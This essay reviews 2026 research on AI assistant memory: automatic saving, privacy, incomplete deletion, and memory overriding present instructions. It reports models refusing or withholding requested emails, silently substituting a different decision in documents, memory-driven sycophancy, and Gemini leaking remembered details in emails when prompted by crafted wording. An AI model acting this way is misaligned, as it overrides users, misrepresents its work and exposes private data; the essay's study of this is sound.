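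Participants would have to agree beforehand to use an assistant that might promote something without telling them. That would probably make some of them wary and the measured effects smaller than in ordinary use. The researchers would also have to exclude health, debt and other subjects where a bad suggestion could do serious harm.

The results would help regulators choose which limits to set. If a year of records added ten percentage points to the share of people choosing the promoted product, expiry dates and standing memory rules would protect people from manipulation as well as from leaks. If records added one point and timing added ten, regulators would have more reason to restrict the signals an assistant uses to decide when to speak, and less reason to restrict ordinary memory. If none of the settings mattered much, rules against hidden aims would deal with most of the problem.

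Companies may already have evidence that partly answers this question. For example, Muse agents may have sent Meta lessons about the timing of nudges. A regulator could ask for those results before anyone recruits volunteers for a study.

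## Do people control what is remembered?

Even if stored records add little to an assistant's persuasive power, they can leak or contain mistakes. People who favour user-governed memory accept these risks because they expect Ana to notice a bad entry and remove it. To do that, she has to know that the assistant has saved something, see everything it has saved, and be able to delete it. In 2026 researchers tested whether these conditions hold in products that millions of people use.

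### Who writes the entries

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's memory store, but users can request a copy of their own data and give it to researchers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had obtained them through the right of access in European data protection law. Each time ChatGPT updates its memory, a tool called "bio" leaves a trace in these files. The researchers used the traces to extract the saved text and link each entry to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in the histories of 65 of the 80 users.

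They then searched those messages for wording such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained any, so they concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent of the entries without being asked. A word search misses some requests, such as "keep this in mind", but it would have to miss a great many to overturn the conclusion that ChatGPT started most entries itself.

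A second study, of users in different countries, produced almost the same figure. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who donated their histories in February 2026. Their search covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted any phrase at least 80 percent similar to one on their list, to allow for misspellings. It classed 95.4 percent of the updates as automatic.

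OpenAI had disclosed this behaviour in its memory FAQ, which stated in January 2026 that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". But another help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Someone who had read only that page would expect almost none of these entries to exist.

Many people presumably want an assistant to learn that they are vegetarian without a formal instruction, though neither team asked the donors which entries they would have refused. Saving memories automatically still changes how people control what is remembered. Ana mostly doesn't choose what goes into the memory and can only remove entries later, if she notices them. OpenAI says ChatGPT notifies users when it saves a memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notification did not appear every time.

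### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the legal definitions of personal data and had it label each entry. It found personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic position, in 28 percent of entries. It put 7 percent in the categories that European law specially protects, most often health. These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time but with the model only 74 percent of the time.

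Few entries were this sensitive, but 54 percent of participants had at least one in a specially protected category and 35 percent had one about health, according to the model's labels. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks.

In a separate round of labelling, GPT-4o found psychological information in 52 percent of the entries. Most of these were less intrusive than they sound, since nearly three-quarters recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. About 14 percent, or roughly 150 entries, recorded an emotion, such as one user's loneliness despite having friends and family.

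The health figures from Zaman and Hoque also call for caution. Their model, Llama 3.3, labelled 41 percent of the memory entries as health disclosures, but 62 percent of those were in a category for details such as age, gender or occupation. The model also gave 82 percent of all entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for text that is general or contains no personal health data. It must have given that score to at least 1,600 of the entries it labelled as health disclosures.

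Of the memory entries, 3.6 percent posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they named a hospital or revealed a stigmatised condition. The share was the same among the users' conversations. It would probably be lower in memory if ChatGPT reliably avoided saving health details without being asked.

### Are the entries true?

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of the entries were grounded in what users had said. They measured this by checking how much of an entry's wording appeared anywhere in the user's history. The figure is probably too high, because a long history contains most common words. The comparison text also included earlier memories, so an old mistake could appear to support a new one. When the researchers compared entries only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47 percent.

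They also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have been accurate, since they drew on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others inferred too much from what the user said. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana.

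This is the same kind of mistake as turning Ana's grumble into a plan to leave her job, though on a subject where it hardly matters. The 65 people averaged about 32 entries each, so at this rate a typical user would have about three entries with little support.

An entry can also become outdated within a month of ChatGPT writing it. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT stored questions about temporary symptoms as lasting facts about the user. In one example, which they altered to protect the user, ChatGPT recorded that the person has a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings. Most people would recover from these symptoms without thinking to tell ChatGPT.

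### What the memory page leaves out

A user can correct such an entry only if she can see it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) compares what assistants show users with what they retain. The researchers invented two people and gave them free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. Each person had 83 attributes, from a blood type to a history of gambling or drug use. The researchers chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

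In June and July 2026, software typed the invented people's conversations into the five products. The attributes came up during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email or planning expenses, and nobody asked the assistants to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the memory. They recorded what the memory page showed and asked the assistants about each attribute in turn ("Do you remember my…?"). A language model checked the answers and matched human judgements on 99 percent of a sample of 500.

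| Product | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes recalled when asked one by one | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.0 |

According to the paper's summary, visible memory reveals around 20 percent less than the assistants store. The average gap is 21 percentage points, measured as a share of all 83 attributes. The assistants recalled only 42 percent of the attributes on average, so their memory pages showed about half of what they could recall. The gap varied widely between products. A Claude user who read the page would have seen as many attributes as the questions revealed, while a Copilot user would have seen none.

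Summaries from the assistant left out information that a complete page would show. When asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", ChatGPT listed 31 percent of the attributes and Claude 6 percent. Precise questions could also fail. Copilot responded that it did not have one invented person's date of birth, then gave it in response to a different prompt.

Jarin and colleagues counted an attribute as stored even if it appeared only once in repeated attempts. ChatGPT recalled 71 percent of the attributes at least once, but only 35 percent of its individual answers contained the right detail. A user who asks only once could therefore get a falsely reassuring answer. The sample was small, with only two invented people. OpenAI was also replacing ChatGPT's memory system that same summer, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

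### A stray "remember"

People often paste emails and notes into a chat, and these may contain phrases such as "remember that my appointment is on Friday". Jarin and colleagues tested whether an assistant would treat such a phrase as an instruction. They pasted in text containing the invented person's details and the word "remember" or something similar, then gave the assistant an ordinary task, such as summarizing the text.

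Copilot stored 65 percent of the attributes under these conditions, up from 40 percent in the ordinary conversations. Claude rose from 31 to 47 percent and Gemini from 34 to 45 percent. ChatGPT, already at 81 percent, rose to 84 percent, while Replika stored less. Claude kept half of the identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, when they were in the pasted text, after keeping none in the ordinary conversations.

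The pasted details all belonged to the account holder, so the test does not show how often an assistant would save facts about the email's sender. But it shows that the 4 percent of entries in which users seemed to ask the assistant to remember something may overstate their control. If Ana pastes an email from her mother that says "remember", a word search would count that word as Ana's request.

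### What is left after deletion

The researchers then deleted everything they could through the products' own controls, which meant the chats and the saved memories. They waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the share of answers that contained the correct detail when they asked about attributes one by one. The "before" columns show the results when they had deleted the chats but kept the saved memories.

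| Product | Ordinary chats: before | Ordinary chats: after | Pasted text: before | Pasted text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |

The researchers also used indirect prompts, such as an urgent request to complete a sentence. Across both kinds of prompt and both kinds of account, ChatGPT gave the correct detail after deletion in 17.8 percent of its answers, Replika in 15.4 percent, Copilot in 10.4 percent, Gemini in 3.7 percent and Claude in 2.1 percent. Gemini's control for deleting memories was unavailable at the time, so its figure reflects only the deletion of chats.

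Lucky guesses could explain some of this, since the paper reports no test of blank accounts, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Gemini answered none of the direct questions correctly after its ordinary chats were gone, which suggests the answers were hard to guess. ChatGPT also produced details as specific as ulcerative colitis and a break with the person's parents.

Copilot's results are the strangest. Deletion made almost no difference after the ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted text. Its deletion may work only some of the time, or the sample may be too small to give a reliable figure. A user who followed the same steps could not tell how much had been deleted.

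Slow deletion is another possible explanation. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to take effect across its systems, and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Those logs should not normally affect ChatGPT's answers, but a background summary might still contain a deleted detail until the system next rewrites it. Asking the same questions again after a month would show whether the details were slow to disappear or had never been deleted.

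### Gemini's emails

Assistants can also disclose remembered details to other people. Of the five assistants, only Gemini would send emails on its own during the tests, so Jarin and colleagues connected it to an email account and left its memory on. They used prompts meant to make it include a particular attribute in a message to someone else. They counted a leak only if the attribute arrived in the email and had not come up in the current conversation.

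Gemini disclosed the attribute in 31.9 percent of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. They included a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Gemini disclosed identifiers less often, at a rate of about 10 percent.

The researchers were trying to draw the details out, so these figures don't mean that a third of Gemini's ordinary emails reveal secrets. The figures show what could happen if a stranger hid similar wording in a web page or message that Ana asked Gemini to read. A complete memory page would let her see that Gemini had stored the surgery, but it would not stop Gemini from revealing it in the email.

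### What people want forgotten

Whether these failures matter to users depends partly on what they want to remove. In the survey behind FENCE, the prototype that applies standing rules to memory, Xu and colleagues asked Americans about real occasions when they had told an AI system something and later wished it would forget. They sorted the 179 incidents by the kind of information involved. After the first 96 people, the remaining 50 reported no new kinds.

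The 15 categories include health, finances, career matters, legal proceedings, ethnic background, religious or political beliefs, sex and the body, romantic relationships, family, traumatic events, and stigmatised activities such as drug use.

The survey cannot show how common such regrets are, because the researchers accepted only people who had one. It is more useful for showing how the regrets came about. Many people had shared the information because they needed advice that depended on it. Others said more than they meant to because they were distressed, short of sleep or drunk. A warning to think before typing would do little for someone who needs the advice, and someone who is drunk may ignore it.

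Afterwards, people struggled to undo the disclosure. Some could not find the right conversation or the control for deleting it. Some deleted the information repeatedly and still doubted it was gone, and the deletion results from FORGETMENOT suggest they had reason to. Others did nothing because they didn't know what would work.

### Would better controls help?

Xu and colleagues compared FENCE with ordinary memory controls in hour-long video sessions. Fifteen people used both, in varying order. Each received an invented scenario modelled on something they had once wanted an AI system to forget, sent a prepared message about it, and then handled the memory however they chose.

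With the ordinary controls, three people found the memory page unaided, seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation, which may leave the memory in place. One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, received confirmation, and tested it by asking for the number. The participant said "I don't believe it" when the chatbot claimed not to know the number, which was still visible higher up in the chat.

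| Median rating | Ordinary controls | With FENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system remembers (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Trust in how it manages memory (out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 |
| Mental effort (out of 9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the drop in effort was not. Participants no longer had to clean up after each conversation, but they had to choose categories beforehand and consider exceptions.

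The improvement in understanding may come partly from the set-up screen, which explained how protected and normal conversations differ before people used FENCE. The ordinary version had no such explanation, and a good one might have helped there too. All the participants had previously wanted an AI system to forget something, which makes them more interested in memory controls than most people. A single session also cannot show whether they would keep their rules up to date for a year.

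Higher trust is a good result only if the protection works. Participants saw a banner saying the system had kept a conversation out of memory, and most had no independent way to check. One proposed opening a new chat and asking about both a protected conversation and an ordinary one. This is a sensible test, but the Copilot example shows that an assistant can deny knowing something and then reveal it. Xu and colleagues recommend that the software itself record each memory decision, rather than the chatbot reporting what it did.

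Encouragingly, people used the choices when they saw them. Only four participants left all 15 categories switched on. One person let the assistant remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again in every chat.

Dash and colleagues propose a different remedy, Attribution Shield, which acts before the message is sent. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a question and suggests a less personal wording, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" instead of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis." In a test on 36 questions, the researchers judged that nearly all the new versions revealed less and that about nine in ten produced an equally useful answer.

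Removing personal details from a question before it reaches the company protects the user even if the company's deletion controls fail. This suits questions with a general answer. But if Ana asks whether a medicine is safe with her antidepressant, the assistant needs to know which antidepressant she takes.

### Does anyone open the settings?

No company appears to have published the share of users who ever open their memory settings, although the companies could easily count them. The donated histories give only indirect clues. Of the 65 people with entries in the study by Dash and colleagues, 25 had apparently asked ChatGPT at least once to save or change something. Some of the other 40 may have used the settings page instead.

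Zaman and Hoque found no memory updates for 291 of their 1,057 users, or 28 percent, and suggest that some may have switched memory off. Others may never have said anything that ChatGPT would save, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people made a deliberate choice.

Some users care a great deal about the memory settings. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes the old list of saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and a large part of why they chose ChatGPT over its rivals. The summary that replaced it groups the information ChatGPT has stored about a user under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and The Decoder reports that users can correct individual entries. According to Zaman and Hoque, users can also switch back to the old list. But anyone who never opens the settings will not discover that option.

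### Inattention or bad design?

One way to tell whether a problem is a failure of design is to ask whether a very careful user would have avoided it. Suppose Ana had been one of the invented people in the ChatGPT test and had read her memory page every evening. She would have seen 33 of her 83 attributes and missed at least 26 others that ChatGPT could recall. If she had then deleted everything, about a quarter of ChatGPT's answers to direct questions would still have been right two days later. Both problems are failures of design, because more diligence would not have helped her.

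If a page lists everything an assistant remembers, an unwanted entry left on it is closer to a failure of the user's attention. The donors in the first study had about 32 entries each, and those in the second had about nine. Most people could read that many in a few minutes, so the number of entries does not explain why wrong ones remained. Muse's hourly updates would give its users far more to read.

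Even here, much of the blame lies with the design. Twelve of the fifteen participants in the FENCE study did not find the memory page, although they were paying attention and had a specific piece of information to deal with. Inattention alone explains a fairly narrow set of lapses, in which people forget to open a temporary chat, say too much at two in the morning, or know about the page and never look at it. Standing rules and expiry dates can catch these.

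But a standing rule protects people only as far as the software enforces it. If a company's memory page omits things and its delete button works only sometimes, a user has little reason to believe that a rule against storing health information works either. Companies would have to list everything from past sessions that the assistant can draw on and make sure that deletion removes all of it. Someone outside the company would have to check that the list is complete and that deletion works.

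Zaman and Hoque note that the data users can download from ChatGPT no longer seems to include the memory entries, so nobody could repeat either study of donated entries on the new summary. An audit with invented people is still possible because it needs only ordinary accounts. FORGETMENOT took about 400 hours of automated conversation to cover all five products. A regulator could repeat it every few months, with more invented people, some blank accounts for comparison, and another round of questions a month after deletion.

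## Should memory ever outrank a present instruction?

In April Ana told her assistant that she was saving for three months off work, and asked it to help her keep to a budget. In October she tells it to book a $900 weekend by the sea. She may be tired and about to undo something she cares about, or she may have decided in August to give up on the time off and not mentioned it. The assistant can't tell which from its records. If it follows them over her request, it may protect a plan she still wants or hold her to one she has dropped.

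Better recall does not necessarily stop an assistant from relying on outdated information about a user. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on keeping agents' memories valid, describes a user who first prefers predictable outings and later talks about exploring unfamiliar neighbourhoods without a plan. When the user asks about tickets for a rigid six-hour tour, the system retrieves both facts but still relies on the old preference because it fails to detect that the newer one has replaced it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a user complained of an AI companion, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded."

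A bad recommendation is easy to ignore, but an assistant can also refuse to do what the user asks. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang of the China Europe International Business School uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant lets its picture of the user, built from past exchanges, override the user's present instruction without permission.

### Refusing the email, or rewriting it

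Yang first searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and collected 118 reports of assistants and companions that drew on a shared history or interfered with what a user wanted. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, said the user was procrastinating and refused. Another assistant mentioned a remark about poor sleep when declining an unrelated technical request. The search terms targeted such complaints, so the reports show that the problem occurs but not how often.

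In a controlled test, Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed an employee, Alex, four months earlier. Depending on the run, the executive remained sure of the decision, wavered, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed course, and asked for an email offering Alex the job back if the conversation had been sure or wavering, or an announcement ruling out Alex's return if it had been regretful. Five of the models also received these requests with no conversation beforehand, and they wrote all 130 documents.

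When they had the history, the models often openly refused or withheld the document until the executive explained or reconsidered. Others delivered a document but changed it, usually by adding apologies or softer language. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Some models silently substituted a different decision, such as delaying the stock market listing and resuming it later.

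| Model | Alex: delivered, of 45 | Alex: changed, of those delivered | Listing: as asked / substituted / withheld, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the listing) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

GPT-5.4 never wrote the email the founder asked for, though a count of delivered documents would suggest that the GPT models followed instructions in both scenarios.

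The models had helped argue for the earlier position, so some may have been defending their own advice more than their understanding of the user. But two AI judges found that in 46 of the 49 cases where a model held back the Alex document without refusing outright, the model cited something specific to the user, mostly the user's own earlier statements. The executive also gave no reason for the reversal, and a human assistant might well have asked for one. The history was all in one long conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how models behave when they draw on memory stored over months.

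A model could have an opinion about the user without acting on it. When the executive later invited comments, the models gave a view based on the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 delivered every document, then gave such a view every time.

### What people did with the wrong letter

In Yang's third study, 360 American adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They picked their best reasons for supporting it and sent a letter recommending it to other investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. The participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and each participant saw one at random.

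Yang recorded whether participants sent a letter and, separately, whether the letter carried out their instruction, a measure called faithful enactment. Afterwards, participants said whether they now wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it.

| What the assistant did | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Now preferred suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
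| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own top reason | 46.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing the history | 55.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| Openly opposed going ahead | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 86.7% | 11.7% | 70.0% |

When the assistant substituted a suspension letter, 45 of 60 people sent it. The full text was on their screens, but nothing marked it as different from the letter they had requested. They rated this assistant about as low as the obedient one on how much it questioned their decision (2.57 against 2.52 out of 7). Open resistance stopped more people from sending a letter, but everyone who sent one sent the letter they had requested.

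Not all of the 75 percent were deceived. Of these 45 people, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension, though the study can't show whether the letter changed their minds or they had noticed the switch and accepted it. The other 11 still wanted to cancel. Such mismatches also occurred when the assistant obeyed. In that group, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation and 26 said they now preferred suspension, so at least 19 must have sent a letter they no longer agreed with. Many participants evidently weren't firmly committed to their decision, as one might expect with imaginary money. The fall in faithful enactment from 88.3 to 11.7 percent is firmer evidence because it is based on comparing each letter with the instruction, not on what people said later.

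An assistant also has reason to speak up, because a well-timed question might have helped those 19 people. But even a polite offer of advice reduced the share of people who sent a letter by 28 percentage points.

### Memory that flatters

Memory can also make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or praises users when they need correction. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students and condensed them into memory profiles. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

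| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles were drawn from the conversations, so they added no facts about the students. But they came with an instruction to personalise, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the facts. If so, a company could reduce the flattery by changing that instruction, without deleting anything.

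How much a user profile increases undeserved agreement depends heavily on the model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users, and counted agreement only where the user's claim did not deserve it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

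*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to how software writes memories. In the study, invented users told a chatbot about a moral principle that would excuse something most people consider wrong, and the researchers later asked a model to judge such a case. GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's view 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full conversation, and 41.2 percent of the time when it had only notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose from 1.1 to 3.5 percent. The notes tended to keep the user's opinion and drop the chatbot's objection to it.

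When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41 to 13 percent, and the model remembered ordinary facts slightly better. With Mem0, the rate was also much lower if the user conceded the point during a critical exchange (6.9 percent) than if the user held firm (42.1 percent).

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher failure rate in *PersistBench*, with a median of 97 percent for sycophancy across 18 models. But they searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure shows how easily someone can provoke the behaviour and is weak evidence about everyday use. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller but still large effect on factual questions. Adding a mistaken memory, such as having learned at school that the Great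 Wall is visible from space, cut one model's accuracy from 56 to 40 percent.

Lock-in and this kind of flattery both give an old statement too much authority. If Ana defended a dubious diet in March and asks a neutral question about it in November, an assistant may agree with what she said in March. Training models to push back more would not necessarily help, because they might push back to defend the old record.

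### Frankfurt's addict and Ulysses' crew

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving, seems to support the case for an assistant that holds to the earlier wish. If he orders the drug, the desire he identifies with is the one the assistant has stored. Frankfurt contrasted him with the "wanton", who, as Pomona College's course notes explain, also has conflicting desires but no preference about which he acts on. Both men would type the same order, so an assistant could not tell them apart by the order alone. An assistant that sees Ana's budget in April and her booking in October likewise sees two conflicting wishes and has no direct evidence of which one she endorses. The earlier wish may have been the considered one, or it may have been a worry she has since got over.

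A long record offers indirect evidence. The moral philosopher Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, suggests that a desire can belong to a person because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires. If Ana has moved money into savings every month and enrolled in a course for the spring, the weekend looks more like a lapse.

But people also change what they care about, partly by deciding to. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on algorithms and authenticity, argues that nobody is born with second-order desires and that people define them over a lifetime. Booking the weekend could be the moment Ana decides she would rather enjoy herself a little now than save everything for one long break. No record of her past could contain that decision, and an assistant that blocked the booking would prevent her from making it.

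One could instead ask which choice Ana will endorse later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes such a test, judging a whole course of events by the person's preferences at the end of it. The result depends on which end point is chosen. Ana may be happy with her choice on the Monday after her trip but regret it in April, when she can't take time off. In any case, the assistant has to act in October, before she has either reaction.

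Ulysses handled a similar conflict by giving instructions beforehand. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The economist Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980) opens with this passage from the *Odyssey* before turning to people who try to quit smoking. Because Ulysses had told the crew which order to ignore, they did not have to infer from his past which of his wishes was the real one. The arrangement would end once the ship was out of earshot.

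### A rule for blocking

These considerations support a rule that an assistant may use memory to ask a question or give a warning, but may use it to block an action only if the user authorised that block beforehand and can revoke it.

If the assistant only asks a question based on a mistaken memory, the damage is limited because the user can correct it, whereas blocking her instruction takes the decision away from her. Prior authorisation makes a difference because she has already said which wish should take priority, so the assistant doesn't have to guess. She must be able to revoke that authorisation because she may change her mind. The rule forbids silent substitution altogether because she cannot correct or revoke something she doesn't know about.

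In Yang's scenario, the assistant should write the email to Alex and put any objection beside it. The risk to the executive is small because a draft does nothing until someone sends it. If the assistant itself is about to send a message or move money, it has to ask first. Yang did not test a reply that included both the requested draft and a warning. In every version with a question or an objection, the first reply contained no draft, which may be why fewer people finished the task. Adding that condition would show whether an assistant can raise a doubt without stopping people who have made up their minds.

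One of Yang's 118 reports is a test case for the part about authorisation. A programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was pleased. The rule permits this refusal, but a commitment never binds if any contrary request revokes it, and it traps the user if no request can. The user therefore needs to settle in advance how to revoke it and how long that takes.

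A delay is a reasonable compromise, because the user can always reverse an earlier instruction, but not on impulse. The length of the delay should depend on the subject. A three-day wait does a gambler little harm, since there will be other bets, but it would prevent a user from accepting a job offer that expires tomorrow.

*SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools that hold people to limits on their own app use, calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge for such tools. Some evidence favours strict enforcement: *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) reports success with a learning platform that admitted students only if they had a current booking, whereas an earlier trial of unenforced scheduling on another course found no effect. However, the settings differed and the newer study was not randomised. The platform also required everyone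 to book, so the study shows that binding schedules can work but not that people would choose them.

### The gambler on a Saturday night

Suppose Tom lost $6,000 on football bets last winter. In March he told his assistant to block transfers to betting sites and, if he ever asked to lift the block, to wait 72 hours and then ask him again. On a Saturday in October he tells it to deposit $500 at a betting site.

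The assistant should refuse, remind him of what he asked for in March, and offer to start the 72 hours. If he confirms on Tuesday night, it makes the deposit. It should not pretend that the payment failed or quietly send the money to his savings account, even if he would thank it later.

Tom might argue against the block, so it matters how it is enforced. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected twelve open-source projects for building AI companions and assistants, and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. At midnight, Tom might talk his way past a language model that has only a written instruction to stop him gambling, but he couldn't talk his way past payment software that rejects the transfer until Tuesday. The code also has to guarantee his way out, or a model that has classified him as an addict could keep extending the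 wait.

The block should cover only what Tom authorised. If he asks the assistant to buy a raffle ticket at his daughter's school, it may ask whether he wants the block to include raffles, but it should buy the ticket if he says no.

Tom might have chosen a limit of $100 a month instead of a ban. An assistant could then mistake the limit for permission to spend. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested shopping agents with a stated ceiling and found that, under permissive instructions, they went ahead with 91 to 99 percent of purchases even as the price approached the ceiling. Tom's limit should stop bets that would take him over $100 a month, but the assistant should not treat it as permission to bet up to that amount.

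The rule is hardest to defend if Tom never asked for a block. The assistant may remind him of his losses and ask whether he is sure. If he is, it should make the payment as long as it makes such payments for other customers. People who most need a block are probably among the least likely to arrange one, so some will lose money that a more forceful assistant would have saved.

An exception for serious harm would help some of them, but the assistant would have to tell a relapse from a recovered gambler's small bet with friends, and no study here has measured how well assistants do that. The company has options that don't depend on guessing about Tom. It could decline to fund bets for anyone, or have the assistant suggest a block on a quiet morning after a loss and let him decide. If he accepts, the company could ask him once a year, but not on a match day, whether to renew the block.

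## Does reliance weaken judgement, and does friction help?

Suppose Ana faces 100 decisions in a year, such as which insurance to renew and how to answer a difficult colleague. She would get 60 right alone, while her assistant gets 80 right. If she follows every suggestion, she makes 20 more good decisions than she would alone, so her reliance is useful. But she also follows 20 bad suggestions and gets no practice at making the decisions herself.

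Following the assistant on those 20 is overreliance. How much harm this does depends on how often she would have been right without the assistant. If her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, she would have got 60 percent of the 20 right, or 12. On the other 80, following the assistant prevents 32 mistakes she would have made alone. Someone who could tell exactly when to overrule it would get 92 right.

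Friction, such as a pause before she accepts the advice, improves her results only if it makes her more selective about which advice she accepts. Suppose the pause leads her to overrule the assistant in 6 of the 12 cases where she is right and it is wrong, and in 4 of the 32 cases where it is right and she is wrong. Her correct decisions then rise from 80 to 82. If the pause only makes her suspicious, so that she overrules a quarter of the suggestions at random, she gains 3 correct decisions and loses 8, which leaves her with 75.

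### After the help stops

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave American adults short sets of problems. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing one word. The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

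| Task (people analysed) | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. The first experiment probably overstates the harm because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took an unaided test beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

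These effects followed 10 to 15 minutes of help, and nobody knows whether they would have lasted until the next day. Payment also didn't depend on correct answers. Someone who has just watched software do fractions may see little point in continuing by hand, whereas Ana has a reason to persist with a decision about her own job. She could still be affected if, as Liu and colleagues suggest, instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder and they ask for help sooner the next time.

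Liu and colleagues describe two trials in education that found losses over longer periods. In Bastani and others (2025), high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

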